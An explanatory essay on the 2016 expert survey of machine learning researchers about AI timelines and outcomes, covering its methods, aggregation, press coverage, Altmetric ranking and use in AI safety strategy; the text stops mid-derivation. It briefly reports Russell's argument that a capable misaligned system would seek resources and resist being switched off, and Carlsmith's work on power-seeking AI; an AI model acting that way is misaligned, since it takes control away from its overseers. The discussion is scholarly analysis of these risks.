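# The influence of the 2016 AI expert survey on later forecasting, strategy and policy

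## What the 2016 survey asked and the figures it published

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), machine learning researchers estimated when machines would outperform people and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the arrival and effects of human-level AI, ran the survey with the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang of Yale and with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks. They released the results in May 2017 as a preprint titled *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper as a Viewpoint in July 2018, with the same main forecast dates in its abstract.

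Writers on AI safety, forecasting and public policy have since drawn mostly on two of the survey's figures. One is an average forecast of a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within 45 years. The other is a median estimate of a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Both figures depend on how the questions were worded, and the 45-year date also depends on how the forecasts were averaged. Some of the survey's other figures support quite different conclusions.

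### Who answered

The team invited the researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey ran online from 3 May to 28 June 2016 and took about 12 minutes. The team offered a payment and left the subject out of the invitation email, because people with strong views on a topic are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

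To check whether the other 79% differed from respondents, the team gathered public data on respondents and on 399 authors who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues regarded these gaps as small and ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured. They could not rule out bias from unmeasured traits, such as opinions about AI.

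The survey had 352 respondents, but each saw a random subset of the questions, so each result is based on fewer answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a later round of the survey, gives 259 answers for the 45-year forecast and 97 for the forecast for the automation of all jobs. Some of the predictions about narrow tasks are based on as few as 24.

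### Two definitions of human-level AI

Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still go to work. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their forecasts exclude the chance of, say, a war that halts research.

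An earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Grace and colleagues set a higher bar, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. All else equal, they expected their definition to produce later dates.

The remaining respondents forecast when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would arrive, defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The definition is close to that of HLMI, but these respondents answered other questions first. They forecast when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go and forecast when that would be automated.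 They were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

### How three answers became one date

Every respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve, which shows for each future year the chance that the event has happened by then. Half of them worked under a fixed-probabilities framing and wrote down the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half worked under a fixed-years framing and wrote down the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (The paper's methods notes give 10, 25 and 50 years. The questionnaire has 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for occupations, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the project's fuller page of results, puts the 40 down to a typo.)

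The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma family, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here *t* is the number of years from now, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A least-squares routine finds the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to each person's three answers. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never come.

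Last, the team took the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

That date can differ from the average of the dates that individuals gave. For example, if Anna gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and Ben within 80, and both their curves are exponential (gamma curves with *k* = 1), the curves are 1 − 2^(−t/20) and 1 − 2^(−t/80). The average of their dates is 50 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% when 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/80) = 1, at about 37 years. Anna's curve is then at 72% and Ben's at 28%.

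The person with short timelines has even more influence on the early end of the curve. Anna and Ben's joint curve reaches 10% after five years, and Anna contributes about eight of those ten percentage points. The survey's aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, probably because a minority with very early dates similarly raised the mean. The median respondent under the fixed-probabilities framing put the 10% point at 15 years, and the median respondent under the fixed-years framing gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years.

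The average curve is easy to misread. In June 2017 the blog Slate Star Codex treated it as the middle respondent's forecast when it wrote that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years. The paper's label for its dates, "median estimates", adds to the confusion. Grace (2017) explains in *Some survey results!*, a set of notes on reading the paper, that "median" there means the 50% point of the averaged distribution.

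Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined the answers differently in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They took the median of all the shape values and the median of all the scale values, and drew a single curve from the two. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outliers and there is evidence that it forecasts better. For Anna and Ben, it gives 50 years, while the averaged curve gives 37. With the real 2016 answers, the difference was much smaller, and the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2058.

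### The published figures

The table lists the results that later writers chose from. The aggregate forecasts come from the paper, and most of the plain medians from AI Impacts' results page. Years are counted from 2016.

| Question | Type of figure | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When will HLMI exist? | Aggregate forecast | 10% within 9 years; 50% within 45 years (2061) |
| | Median, fixed probabilities | 10% in 15 years; 50% in 40; 90% in 100 |
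| | Median, fixed years | 1% by year 10; 10% by year 20; 30% by year 40 |
| | Aggregate, by place of undergraduate study | 50% within 30 years (Asia); within 74 years (North America) |
| When will FAOL be feasible? | Aggregate forecast | 10% within 20 years; 50% within 122 years (2138) |
| | Median, fixed probabilities | 10% in 50 years; 50% in 90 (100 in the paper's own table); 90% in 200 |
| | Median, fixed years | 0% by year 10; 0.01% by year 20; 3% by year 50 |
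| Long-run impact of HLMI on humanity | Median probability of each outcome | Extremely good 20%; on balance good 25%; neutral 20%; on balance bad 10%; extremely bad 5% |
| | Mean probability of each outcome | 27%; 30%; 20%; 14%; 9% (same order) |
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions | Median probability | 10% within 2 years of HLMI; 50% within 30 years |
| Dramatic speed-up in global technological progress | Median probability | 20% within 2 years of HLMI; 80% within 30 years |
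| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | Share of respondents | 29% likely or quite likely; 21% about even; 50% unlikely or quite unlikely |
| Should society give more priority to research on minimizing AI risks? | Share of respondents | 48% more; 12% less |

An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research, including AI research, and so speed up their own improvement. The 48% in the paper's text appears as 47% in its table and as 49% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which also gives the mean outcome probabilities.

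Respondents also dated 32 narrower milestones, and gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. The abstract lists three of these, translation (2024), school essays (2026) and a bestseller (2049), together with three jobs: truck driver (2027), retail salesperson (2031) and surgeon (2053). Grace warned against reading such a list as a ranking. Respondents dated "math research" as a narrow task and "AI researcher" as a whole occupation, and an occupation should be automated later than a similar-sounding task, whatever the subject.

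### Several answers to "when?"

The largest gap in the table is between HLMI and FAOL, which was forecast 77 years later. Logically, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the median probability at the twenty-year mark was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the team assigned the questions at random, so a gap this large is hard to attribute to differences between the two groups.

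The cause of the gap is unknown. Grace and colleagues, who found it again in later rounds, list several possible explanations in their 2024 report. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious about automation in general. Some respondents may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work, or may have estimated when workers would actually be replaced, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. Slate Star Codex also pointed out that respondents rated AI researcher the hardest of the four listed jobs to automate, about 80 years away, yet placed the automation of all jobs some 40 years after that.

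The fixed-years framing also pushed dates later. When respondents were given a 50% probability and asked for the year, the median answer was 40 years away. When they were given 40 years and asked for the probability, the median answer was 30%. Both questions ask for points on the same curve, so the answers should agree, but the team saw this effect in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. They averaged the two framings because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later expert survey, also describes this question as unresolved.

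Grace and colleagues called the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) "logically similar", but did not average the answers. A combined curve would have crossed 50% somewhere between 2061 and 2138. The abstract gives both forecasts, a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120 years (rounded). Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the gap "makes it hard to argue AI experts actually have a strong opinion on this".

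An author who wanted one date from the survey had to choose among several. The aggregate HLMI forecast gives 2061. The plain median under fixed probabilities gives 2057 by Grace's reckoning, and the revised paper used that figure to compare its result with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, because Walsh's question was almost identical. The forecast was 2046 among respondents who had studied in Asia and 2090 among those who had studied in North America. FAOL gives 2138, or about 2106 by the plain median. Each date accurately reports what some respondents answered. The 2061 figure has the advantage of using both framings and the larger group of respondents, but quoting it alone leaves out the jobs question, which moved the answer further than any other change the team made.

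Grace and colleagues were cautious about expert forecasts. They cited a long-running study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but hoped that regular trends in technology and pooling many guesses would make AI researchers' forecasts more useful.

### Outcomes and safety research

The outcome question asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists at some unspecified point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run results, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% figure is the median probability given to the worst of the five. It is therefore conditional on HLMI and covers any extremely bad result, not only extinction.

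The five medians add up to 80%, because the middle answer for each outcome comes from a different person. The means add up to 100%. The mean for the worst outcome is 9%, above the median of 5%, because some respondents gave it a much higher probability. The median is less sensitive to those answers, and it is the figure Grace and colleagues put in the paper. Grace found it especially notable that a group of scientists gave their own field a one-in-twenty chance of a result near human extinction, but added that the number "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something".

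The answers to the safety questions can also be reported with different emphases. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system whose goals do not quite match human values will seek resources and resist being switched off, and may push whatever its goals leave out to extremes. Seventy percent agreed that the argument points to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% rated work on the problem now as less valuable, or much less valuable, than work on other problems in the field, and only 5% placed it among the most important. AI Impacts summed up these answers as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That description fits the answers about whether the problem is real, but it fits the answers about the value of working on it now much less well.

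## How the paper became widely known in 2017

Grace and colleagues posted their paper on 24 May 2017 to arXiv, an online archive where researchers share work before journal review. AI Impacts dates its own page of results to 14 December 2016, but it kept editing the page until 2021, so it is unclear how much the page contained before the preprint came out. On 25 May, two Reddit users shared the preprint on three AI forums. These are the earliest Reddit posts about it logged by Altmetric, a company that counts online mentions of research. Press reports followed within two weeks.

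Altmetric ranked the paper 16th in its annual list of the 100 most-discussed research articles, released on 12 December 2017. Grace and colleagues published the journal version on 31 July 2018, in a special track on AI and society, a year after the preprint became widely known.

### What reporters took from the abstract

The abstract lists forecast dates for six tasks and jobs, then gives the 45-year and 120-year forecasts, and then includes a remark that Asian respondents expected these dates much sooner than North Americans did. A reporter who read only the abstract would not have seen the 5% figure, which appears later in the paper, in the third of four findings about the longer term. That finding opens with the statement that respondents thought good outcomes likely.

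The press coverage was also mostly about dates. *Media*, a page on Grace's website, lists 23 articles and posts from 2017, including reports by the BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist and MIT Technology Review. Eight of the headlines give either 45 years or the year 2060. Only two of those eight mention that the date marks a 50% chance, and none of the 23 headlines gives the 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, that median was again 5%, but five of the nine headlines on Grace's list gave a 5% chance of extinction or of AI wiping out humanity. New Scientist's 2017 headline was about AI beating people at everything by 2060, and its 2024 headline was about a 5% chance of extinction. Grace's list is abridged, and by 2024 reporters were probably already looking for a number on extinction, so the 2017 abstract explains only part of the difference.

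Reporters left out the probability more often than any other caveat. LBC (2017), a British talk radio station, told its audience that AI would beat humans at everything in less than 50 years. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* gives the 50% chance in its first sentence but omits it from the headline. The omission matters because half of the probability in the averaged forecast falls after 2061, some of it more than a century away.

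Several reporters also treated forecasts of what machines could do as forecasts of what they would be doing. *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), the World Economic Forum's republication of a Business Insider article, said not to expect a human at the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. Digital Journal reported that robots would be performing most surgery by 2053. Neither claim follows from the survey answers, which were about feasibility.

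The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs led to a different mistake. TechRepublic's headline gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans in every job in 45 years, although the respondents who considered jobs had given a 50% chance of that in 122 years. The Register used the jobs forecast and told readers that their work might be automated within 120 years. Neither headline indicated that the survey had produced two conflicting forecasts.

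Some reports were more careful. Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017) gave both forecasts with their probabilities, the number of authors contacted and the 21% response rate. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, in the online magazine Inverse, mentioned that the forecasts ranged widely, but credited the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation, instead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

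Critics often responded to press reports of the survey rather than to the paper itself. On 6 June, a blogger at Utrecht University, in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), rejected the prediction, as reported by New Scientist, that AI would outperform humans on every task around 2060. The post argued that computers of the present kind would never write good poems, do philosophy or show compassion. This is a real objection to any forecast that approaches 100%, as all the survey's fitted curves do. But the survey had not predicted HLMI for 2060, and its instructions excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, which arguably covers compassion. The blogger also noted that Elon Musk had replied on Twitter with a much earlier date, between 2030 and 2040. The press covered Musk's reply too, and Nature World News put both dates in one headline.

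### What the Altmetric rank measures

Altmetric ranked the papers by their Attention Scores on 15 November 2017. The score is a weighted count of mentions. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), a blog on academic publishing, a news story counted for 8 points at the time, a blog post for 5, a tweet for 1 and a public Facebook post for 0.25. Altmetric gave 3 points for a mention in a policy document. According to the University of Adelaide's guide to the score, the company also adjusts the total for who mentions a paper and counts each person only once per source.

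NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017), a notice from the American body that sets information standards, gives the survey paper's counts on that day as 4,708 tweets, 137 news stories and 24 Facebook posts. With the published weights, these add up as follows:

4,708 × 1 + 137 × 8 + 24 × 0.25 = 5,810

The paper's actual score was almost certainly lower than 5,810. Enago's *Altmetric Identifies the Top 100 Articles for 2017* gives the top article's score as 5,876, and fourteen other papers are unlikely to have fitted into the 66 points between the two. Altmetric's adjustments presumably account for the difference, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021) found that the score of a *Nature* paper on the coronavirus did not match the company's stated weights either.

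The paper owed its place on the list far more to Twitter than was usual. Tweets make up 81% of its rough sum. The Scholarly Kitchen did the same calculation for all 100 papers in 2017 and found that tweets contributed 42% and news stories 54%. The survey paper had about 34 tweets for every news story, compared with roughly six for the list as a whole.

Many of the tweets about the paper contained little more than its title. Altmetric's log includes a long run of retweets of one account's message, which gives the title and the claim that AI will outperform humans in many activities within ten years. The retweets are undated and may come from after November 2017, but they show how one post can add dozens of mentions even if nobody has read past the abstract.

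Altmetric acknowledges that its score "measures attention, not quality", and people also mention papers to disagree with them. The score counts only public mentions that link to the paper or that the company's text search can match to it, so a tweet linking to New Scientist's article would probably not have registered. The score is also a poor guide to influence on policy. A citation in a government report added less than half as much to it as one news story, although the report might matter more than all 137 stories together. When The Scholarly Kitchen complained that nobody had validated the weights, Altmetric replied under the post that they were "unquestionably subjective".

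Most papers on the list came from other fields. It included 53 papers in medical science and 17 in biology, according to Research Information's *Altmetric releases Top 100 research articles*, and the top three were about dietary fat, the mental health of PhD students and the survival of patients treated by female doctors. NISO named only three papers in information science, two of them about the effects of smartphones and social media on their users. A forecast of when machines would take people's jobs was relevant to more readers than most computer science papers are, because nearly every reader has a job or expects to have one.

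Altmetric required articles on its 2017 list to be "primarily research & peer reviewed", according to notes that the librarian Gary Price reproduced in *Rankings* (Price, 2017). The survey paper had not yet appeared in a journal. The rules that Altmetric published with the 2018 list admit preprints intended for publication, and the company seems to have made the same exception in 2017. A place on the list therefore did not mean that reviewers had approved the paper.

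### The rank as a credential

The ranking soon brought the paper new readers. In January 2018 the website RealKM reviewed it in a series on Altmetric's top 100. The paper's authors and their organisations then began to cite the rank as an achievement. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that Allan Dafoe founded, has a page for the paper that gives the opening of the abstract, then the 16th place and a list of news outlets that includes The Economist. Grace's *Media* page puts the rank under "Honors", beside her inclusion in *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI.

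AI Impacts was still citing the paper's 2017 ranking in October 2025, when it published an *FAQ* defending the survey's methods. Near the top, Grace writes that the first survey was "the 16th 'most discussed' paper in the world in 2017". She uses the rank to show that people pay attention to the surveys, and argues for their credibility on other grounds, such as the sample size, the vague invitation and the low number of people who dropped out. But because the rank appears so early in a defence of the methodology, readers may take it as part of that defence.

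The phrase "in the world" is also an overstatement. The list excluded opinion pieces, and The Scholarly Kitchen points out that an article by Barack Obama in *Science* scored higher than anything on it. Altmetric had no data from LinkedIn or from several large Chinese platforms, including WeChat.

### Which kinds of authority bear on accuracy

A survey can accurately report what researchers believed whether or not their forecasts turn out to be right. Most of the paper's claims to authority concern only how accurately it reported those beliefs, and a few concern neither that nor whether the forecasts were right.

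Altmetric data show the attention the paper received. Business Insider and Future Timeline attributed the study to Oxford and Yale, and neither credited AI Impacts when introducing it, although Grace and Salvatier had run the survey there. The universities' names give a reader some reason to expect competent work, but they have no bearing on the 352 respondents, who came from many other institutions and whose forecasts the study reports.

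Sample size is a stronger claim, since the survey was large for its time. The closest precedent, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had 170 respondents, and most earlier polls were smaller. The table includes an early 2017 poll by Toby Walsh, summarised in AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*.

| Poll | People asked | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
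| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Not given |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Conference participants | Up to 123 per question | Not given |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Participants in a conference on general AI | 21 | Unknown |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Conference participants | 35 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, two of them from conferences | 170 | 31% |
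| The 2016 survey | All authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts | 849 | Not given |

The extra respondents made the 2016 survey only slightly more precise than Müller and Bostrom's. In a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is 7.5 percentage points for Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents and about 6 for the 259 people who answered the 2016 question about HLMI. A larger sample would not have removed the 77-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs.

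How the team chose the sample matters more. Müller and Bostrom had a higher response rate, but 115 of their 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted, and who knew who was asking. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an "extremely bad" result an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI authors gave it 8%, so the overall figure of 18% depends heavily on how many people from each group replied. Grace and colleagues avoided choosing the mix themselves by inviting every author at two large conferences. This is a better reason to trust their survey than its 352 responses, although four in five of the invited authors did not answer.

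Grace and colleagues also cited Walsh's poll as a sign that their results were robust. Its median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues had found. They had called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs, but it used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition, which should have produced earlier dates. His experts gave slightly later ones. Respondents may not have paid much attention to the definitions, in which case the similar dates are weaker evidence that the results were robust.

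Peer review came a year after the headlines. Reviewers can check whether a team sampled, calculated and reported properly, but not whether 2061 was a good guess. Citation counts are even harder to interpret, because an author may cite a forecast to dispute it or just to give a date in an introduction. Scinapse, a database of academic papers, listed 360 citations of the journal version in December 2025, and the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, listed 464 in April 2026. The two figures probably come from different indexes, but the paper is well cited by either count.

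The best evidence on whether the researchers were right would be their forecasting record. Grace and colleagues made this point themselves, since respondents had expected most of the narrow milestones within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Through a Glass Darkly* returned to the survey in this spirit, treating the answers as a time capsule of expert opinion. A good record on translation or card games would still be limited evidence about a date 45 years away, which may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

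In the FAQ, Grace writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. She argues that they are still valuable because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and the answers show that many researchers are at least uncertain. To show this, the survey only has to be accurate about what researchers believe.

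## How AI safety strategists used the timeline figures

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have practical reasons to want to know when it will arrive. If human-level AI is centuries away, today's safety research may be wasted, because engineers may build it with methods nobody has thought of yet. If it is ten years away, funders should favour research that applies to current methods, and governments have little time to write rules or negotiate treaties. If it is several decades away, there is time to train researchers and wait for better evidence.

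A forecast date alone cannot determine AI safety strategy. Scott Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex in 2017 that a person can expect AI soon and think it safe, or expect it late and still want to prepare now.

The usual argument for starting AI safety work early is that experts give human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades, that the date is too uncertain to rule out an early arrival, and that preparation may take a long time. The 2016 survey is evidence for only the first two premises, since its questions didn't cover how long preparation would take.

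### A chance within two decades

Allan Dafoe, who had helped to run the survey, cited it in the first paragraph of *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda on the rules and institutions that could steer advanced AI. He wrote that AI experts saw a "non-trivial probability" that AI would soon be able to transform welfare, wealth or power as much as nuclear weapons or even the industrial revolution had. He put this probability at about 10% within one decade and 25% within two. He called these possibilities "strikingly neglected" and concluded that working on them was a high-leverage opportunity.

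The percentages refer to HLMI, so Dafoe was using machines that beat people at every task as a stand-in for any AI that transforms the world. This is a conservative choice, because AI could radically change an economy or a war long before it could do everything. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, had defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe quoted that standard but lowered it to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", which makes an early arrival even more likely.

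Dafoe's footnote is less careful, attributing the percentages to the "median respondent" when they match the aggregate forecast. That forecast reaches 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, and a straight line between those points gives 13% for 2028 and 24% for 2038, one and two decades after the agenda came out. The median respondent did not reach 10% until 15 or 20 years, depending on the framing, so Dafoe presented the average as the typical researcher's view.

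In the agenda's abstract, Dafoe went further and wrote that experts "expect" superhuman capabilities in strategic domains in the coming decades, without giving a probability. The survey's HLMI figures, which concern all tasks, do not establish this claim, though it may be true because strategic domains, such as cyber operations or persuasion, are narrower.

Little else in the agenda depends on the survey. To motivate the research, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could bring superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. That scenario raises the same questions about racing and safety whether HLMI is most likely to arrive in 2061 or 2138.

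80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. In April 2016, the month before the survey received its first response, its article *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a new profile of the problem and told readers that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence this century.

Robert Wiblin made the early-start argument most plainly in the 2017 edition of the profile. He wrote that surveys of computer scientists showed a significant chance, "perhaps around 10%", of human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, so it was "worth starting now just in case". He was describing an older survey of the 100 most-cited computer scientists, which used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence. Of the 29 who replied, more than half gave at least even odds of reaching it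 by 2050. Even so, Wiblin's loose wording fits the 2016 medians better than Dafoe's figures do.

The organisation did use the 2016 survey a year later, but to raise doubts about forecasting. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, introduced a podcast interview with Katja Grace by listing the survey's dates for truck drivers, retail staff, bestselling authors and surgeons, then asked how seriously anyone should take those dates. Grace answered that such guesses are "only weak evidence".

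### An uncertain date

Alexander used the survey to argue against people who were too sure that AI was far off. He had often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The survey showed that this was false, and he concluded that people should "be less certain about this kind of thing". This is probably the safest use anyone made of the timeline figures. A claim that no researcher holds a view is false if even a few do, so the low response rate and the method of averaging don't matter much.

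However, he exaggerated when he wrote that a few dozen of the experts were completely certain of human-level AI before 2050. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing could not have expressed certainty, because the form asked only for the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The rest of each forecast came from a fitted gamma curve, which soon comes very close to 100% for someone who gave early dates.

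Authors could also cite the survey for the spread of its forecasts without taking a date from it. *Scaling Up Humanity*, an essay on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, opens with the point that expert opinions on timing "vary widely", from the next few decades to much later, and cites the survey paper. Quoting the spread avoids having to choose between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

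Uncertainty alone is not a reason to start early, since it makes late dates possible as well as early ones. Wiblin argued for early preparation by analogy with fire insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down. The analogy works if preparing too early does little harm and preparing too late does a great deal.

Like Dafoe, Alexander was close to the survey, and he disclosed in his post that Grace was his girlfriend. Their use of the survey shows that its figures circulated among people who already took AI risk seriously, but it is weak evidence that the survey persuaded anyone else.

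### Preparation that takes a long time

In his 2017 profile, Wiblin answered the objection that it is too early to work on AI safety. He argued that the work should start now even if human-level AI were at least 50 years away, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make such a system pursue the goals people intend. The solution may need a series of insights that have to come one after another, so adding researchers at the end could not make up for lost time. Work done now could also build a community of researchers who can act later.

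Dafoe added a political reason not to delay, even if the technology is far off. Countries and companies may find it easier to agree on how to share the wealth from advanced AI while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will own it.

A simple inequality separates the forecast from the rest of the argument. Let *p* be the chance that powerful AI arrives before unhurried preparation would be complete, and *d* the chance that this leads to disaster. Let *r* be the share of that danger which an early start removes, *L* the size of the loss, and *c* the cost of starting now. An early start is worthwhile if

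*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The survey's dates affect only *p*. Cutting *p* from 10% to 1% makes the benefit ten times smaller, but if *L* is the death of everyone alive and *c* is a few million dollars a year, the benefit can still be far larger than the cost. The argument could therefore still hold after large changes in the dates.

The argument is more vulnerable to a low *r*. If today's research has no bearing on future systems, *r* is close to zero and an early date does not help the argument. The 2017 profile reflects this. In it, 80,000 Hours scored AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, without scoring timing separately, and estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by only about 1%.

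Most of the survey's respondents did not accept the conclusion, and rated work on Russell's problem now as less valuable than other work in the field. Alexander tried to measure the mismatch. He estimated that 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years, that 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and that 70% accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying the three gives

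0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14

About 14% of experts would then believe that AI might arrive soon and be superintelligent and hostile, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. Alexander warned that, without the individual answers, he could not tell whether the same people held all three beliefs. His first number is also too high because it rests on the same confusion of average and median as Dafoe's footnote.

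Alexander offered two explanations for the mismatch. The experts may have had good reason to think that things would turn out fine, or they may have been like people who agree that they ought to give far more to charity and then do not. A third possibility is that respondents were comparing safety with other problems in AI, whereas 80,000 Hours was comparing it with other uses of a career at a time when it estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on the problem. A strategist who accepts these researchers' timelines but rejects their view of the value of safety work should still explain why. The obvious explanation is that the researchers know AI but have not studied its risks or its long-run course, but that would also weaken their forecasts.

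### The same argument with other dates

The table shows the survey's forecasts for the period Wiblin had in mind. The first two twenty-year figures and the 11% are straight-line estimates between published points. The others come from Grace and colleagues or from AI Impacts' fuller results page.

| Figure used | Chance within 10 years of 2016 | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, aggregate forecast | About 11% | About 22% |
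| HLMI, median, fixed probabilities | Under 10% | About 18% |
| HLMI, median, fixed years | 1% | 10% |
| FAOL, aggregate forecast | Under 10% | 10% |
| FAOL, median, fixed probabilities | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| FAOL, median, fixed years | 0% | 0.01% |

The first four rows all support a chance of around 10% within 20 years, but only the first gives the best-known early figure, 10% within nine years. Those nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI. This is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. Given no HLMI by then, the same curve gives a 44% chance by 2061 instead of 50%, since (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.44.

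The FAOL medians weaken the case for an early start much more. Under the fixed-years framing, the chance within twenty years falls from 10% to 0.01%, which reduces the benefit of insuring against a fast arrival a thousandfold. A strategist who accepted that figure would have to rely on the third premise, that the work might take 50 years or more. Even within 50 years, the median FAOL probability is only 3% under one framing and 10% under the other. An early start might still be sensible, but it would mean building a field slowly, with little reason to hurry research on current methods.

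The choice of question matters just as much for arguments with a fixed end date. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on AI systems that seek power to estimate the probability that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, which he later raised to above 10%. The chance of a catastrophe by 2070 cannot exceed the chance that dangerous systems exist by then. The aggregate HLMI forecast passes 50% in 2061, so it is easily compatible with a 5% risk. The fixed-years median for FAOL is 3% by 2066, which would make a 5% risk hard to justify if only machines that can do every job are dangerous. Systems could presumably seek power without being able to do every job, so the FAOL forecast sets only a loose limit on the risk.

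### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

The main objection to all these uses is that machine learning researchers are not trained forecasters. Dafoe raised it himself in the footnote that cites the survey, warning that the forecasts are not "especially reliable". Nobody knew whether the respondents were calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. He also noted that they had no expertise in forecasting or in the large-scale development of AI. He kept the figures because they offered a perspective on timelines and because, in his informal judgement, more careful approaches gave similar dates.

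In their paper, Grace and colleagues had answered this objection by pointing to steady long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and in AI performance on games, logic problems and computer vision. They also cited the benefit of pooling many guesses.

Combining predictions helps only with errors that differ from person to person. If each respondent's error consists of a shared bias *b* and an independent part with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* answers is

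*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

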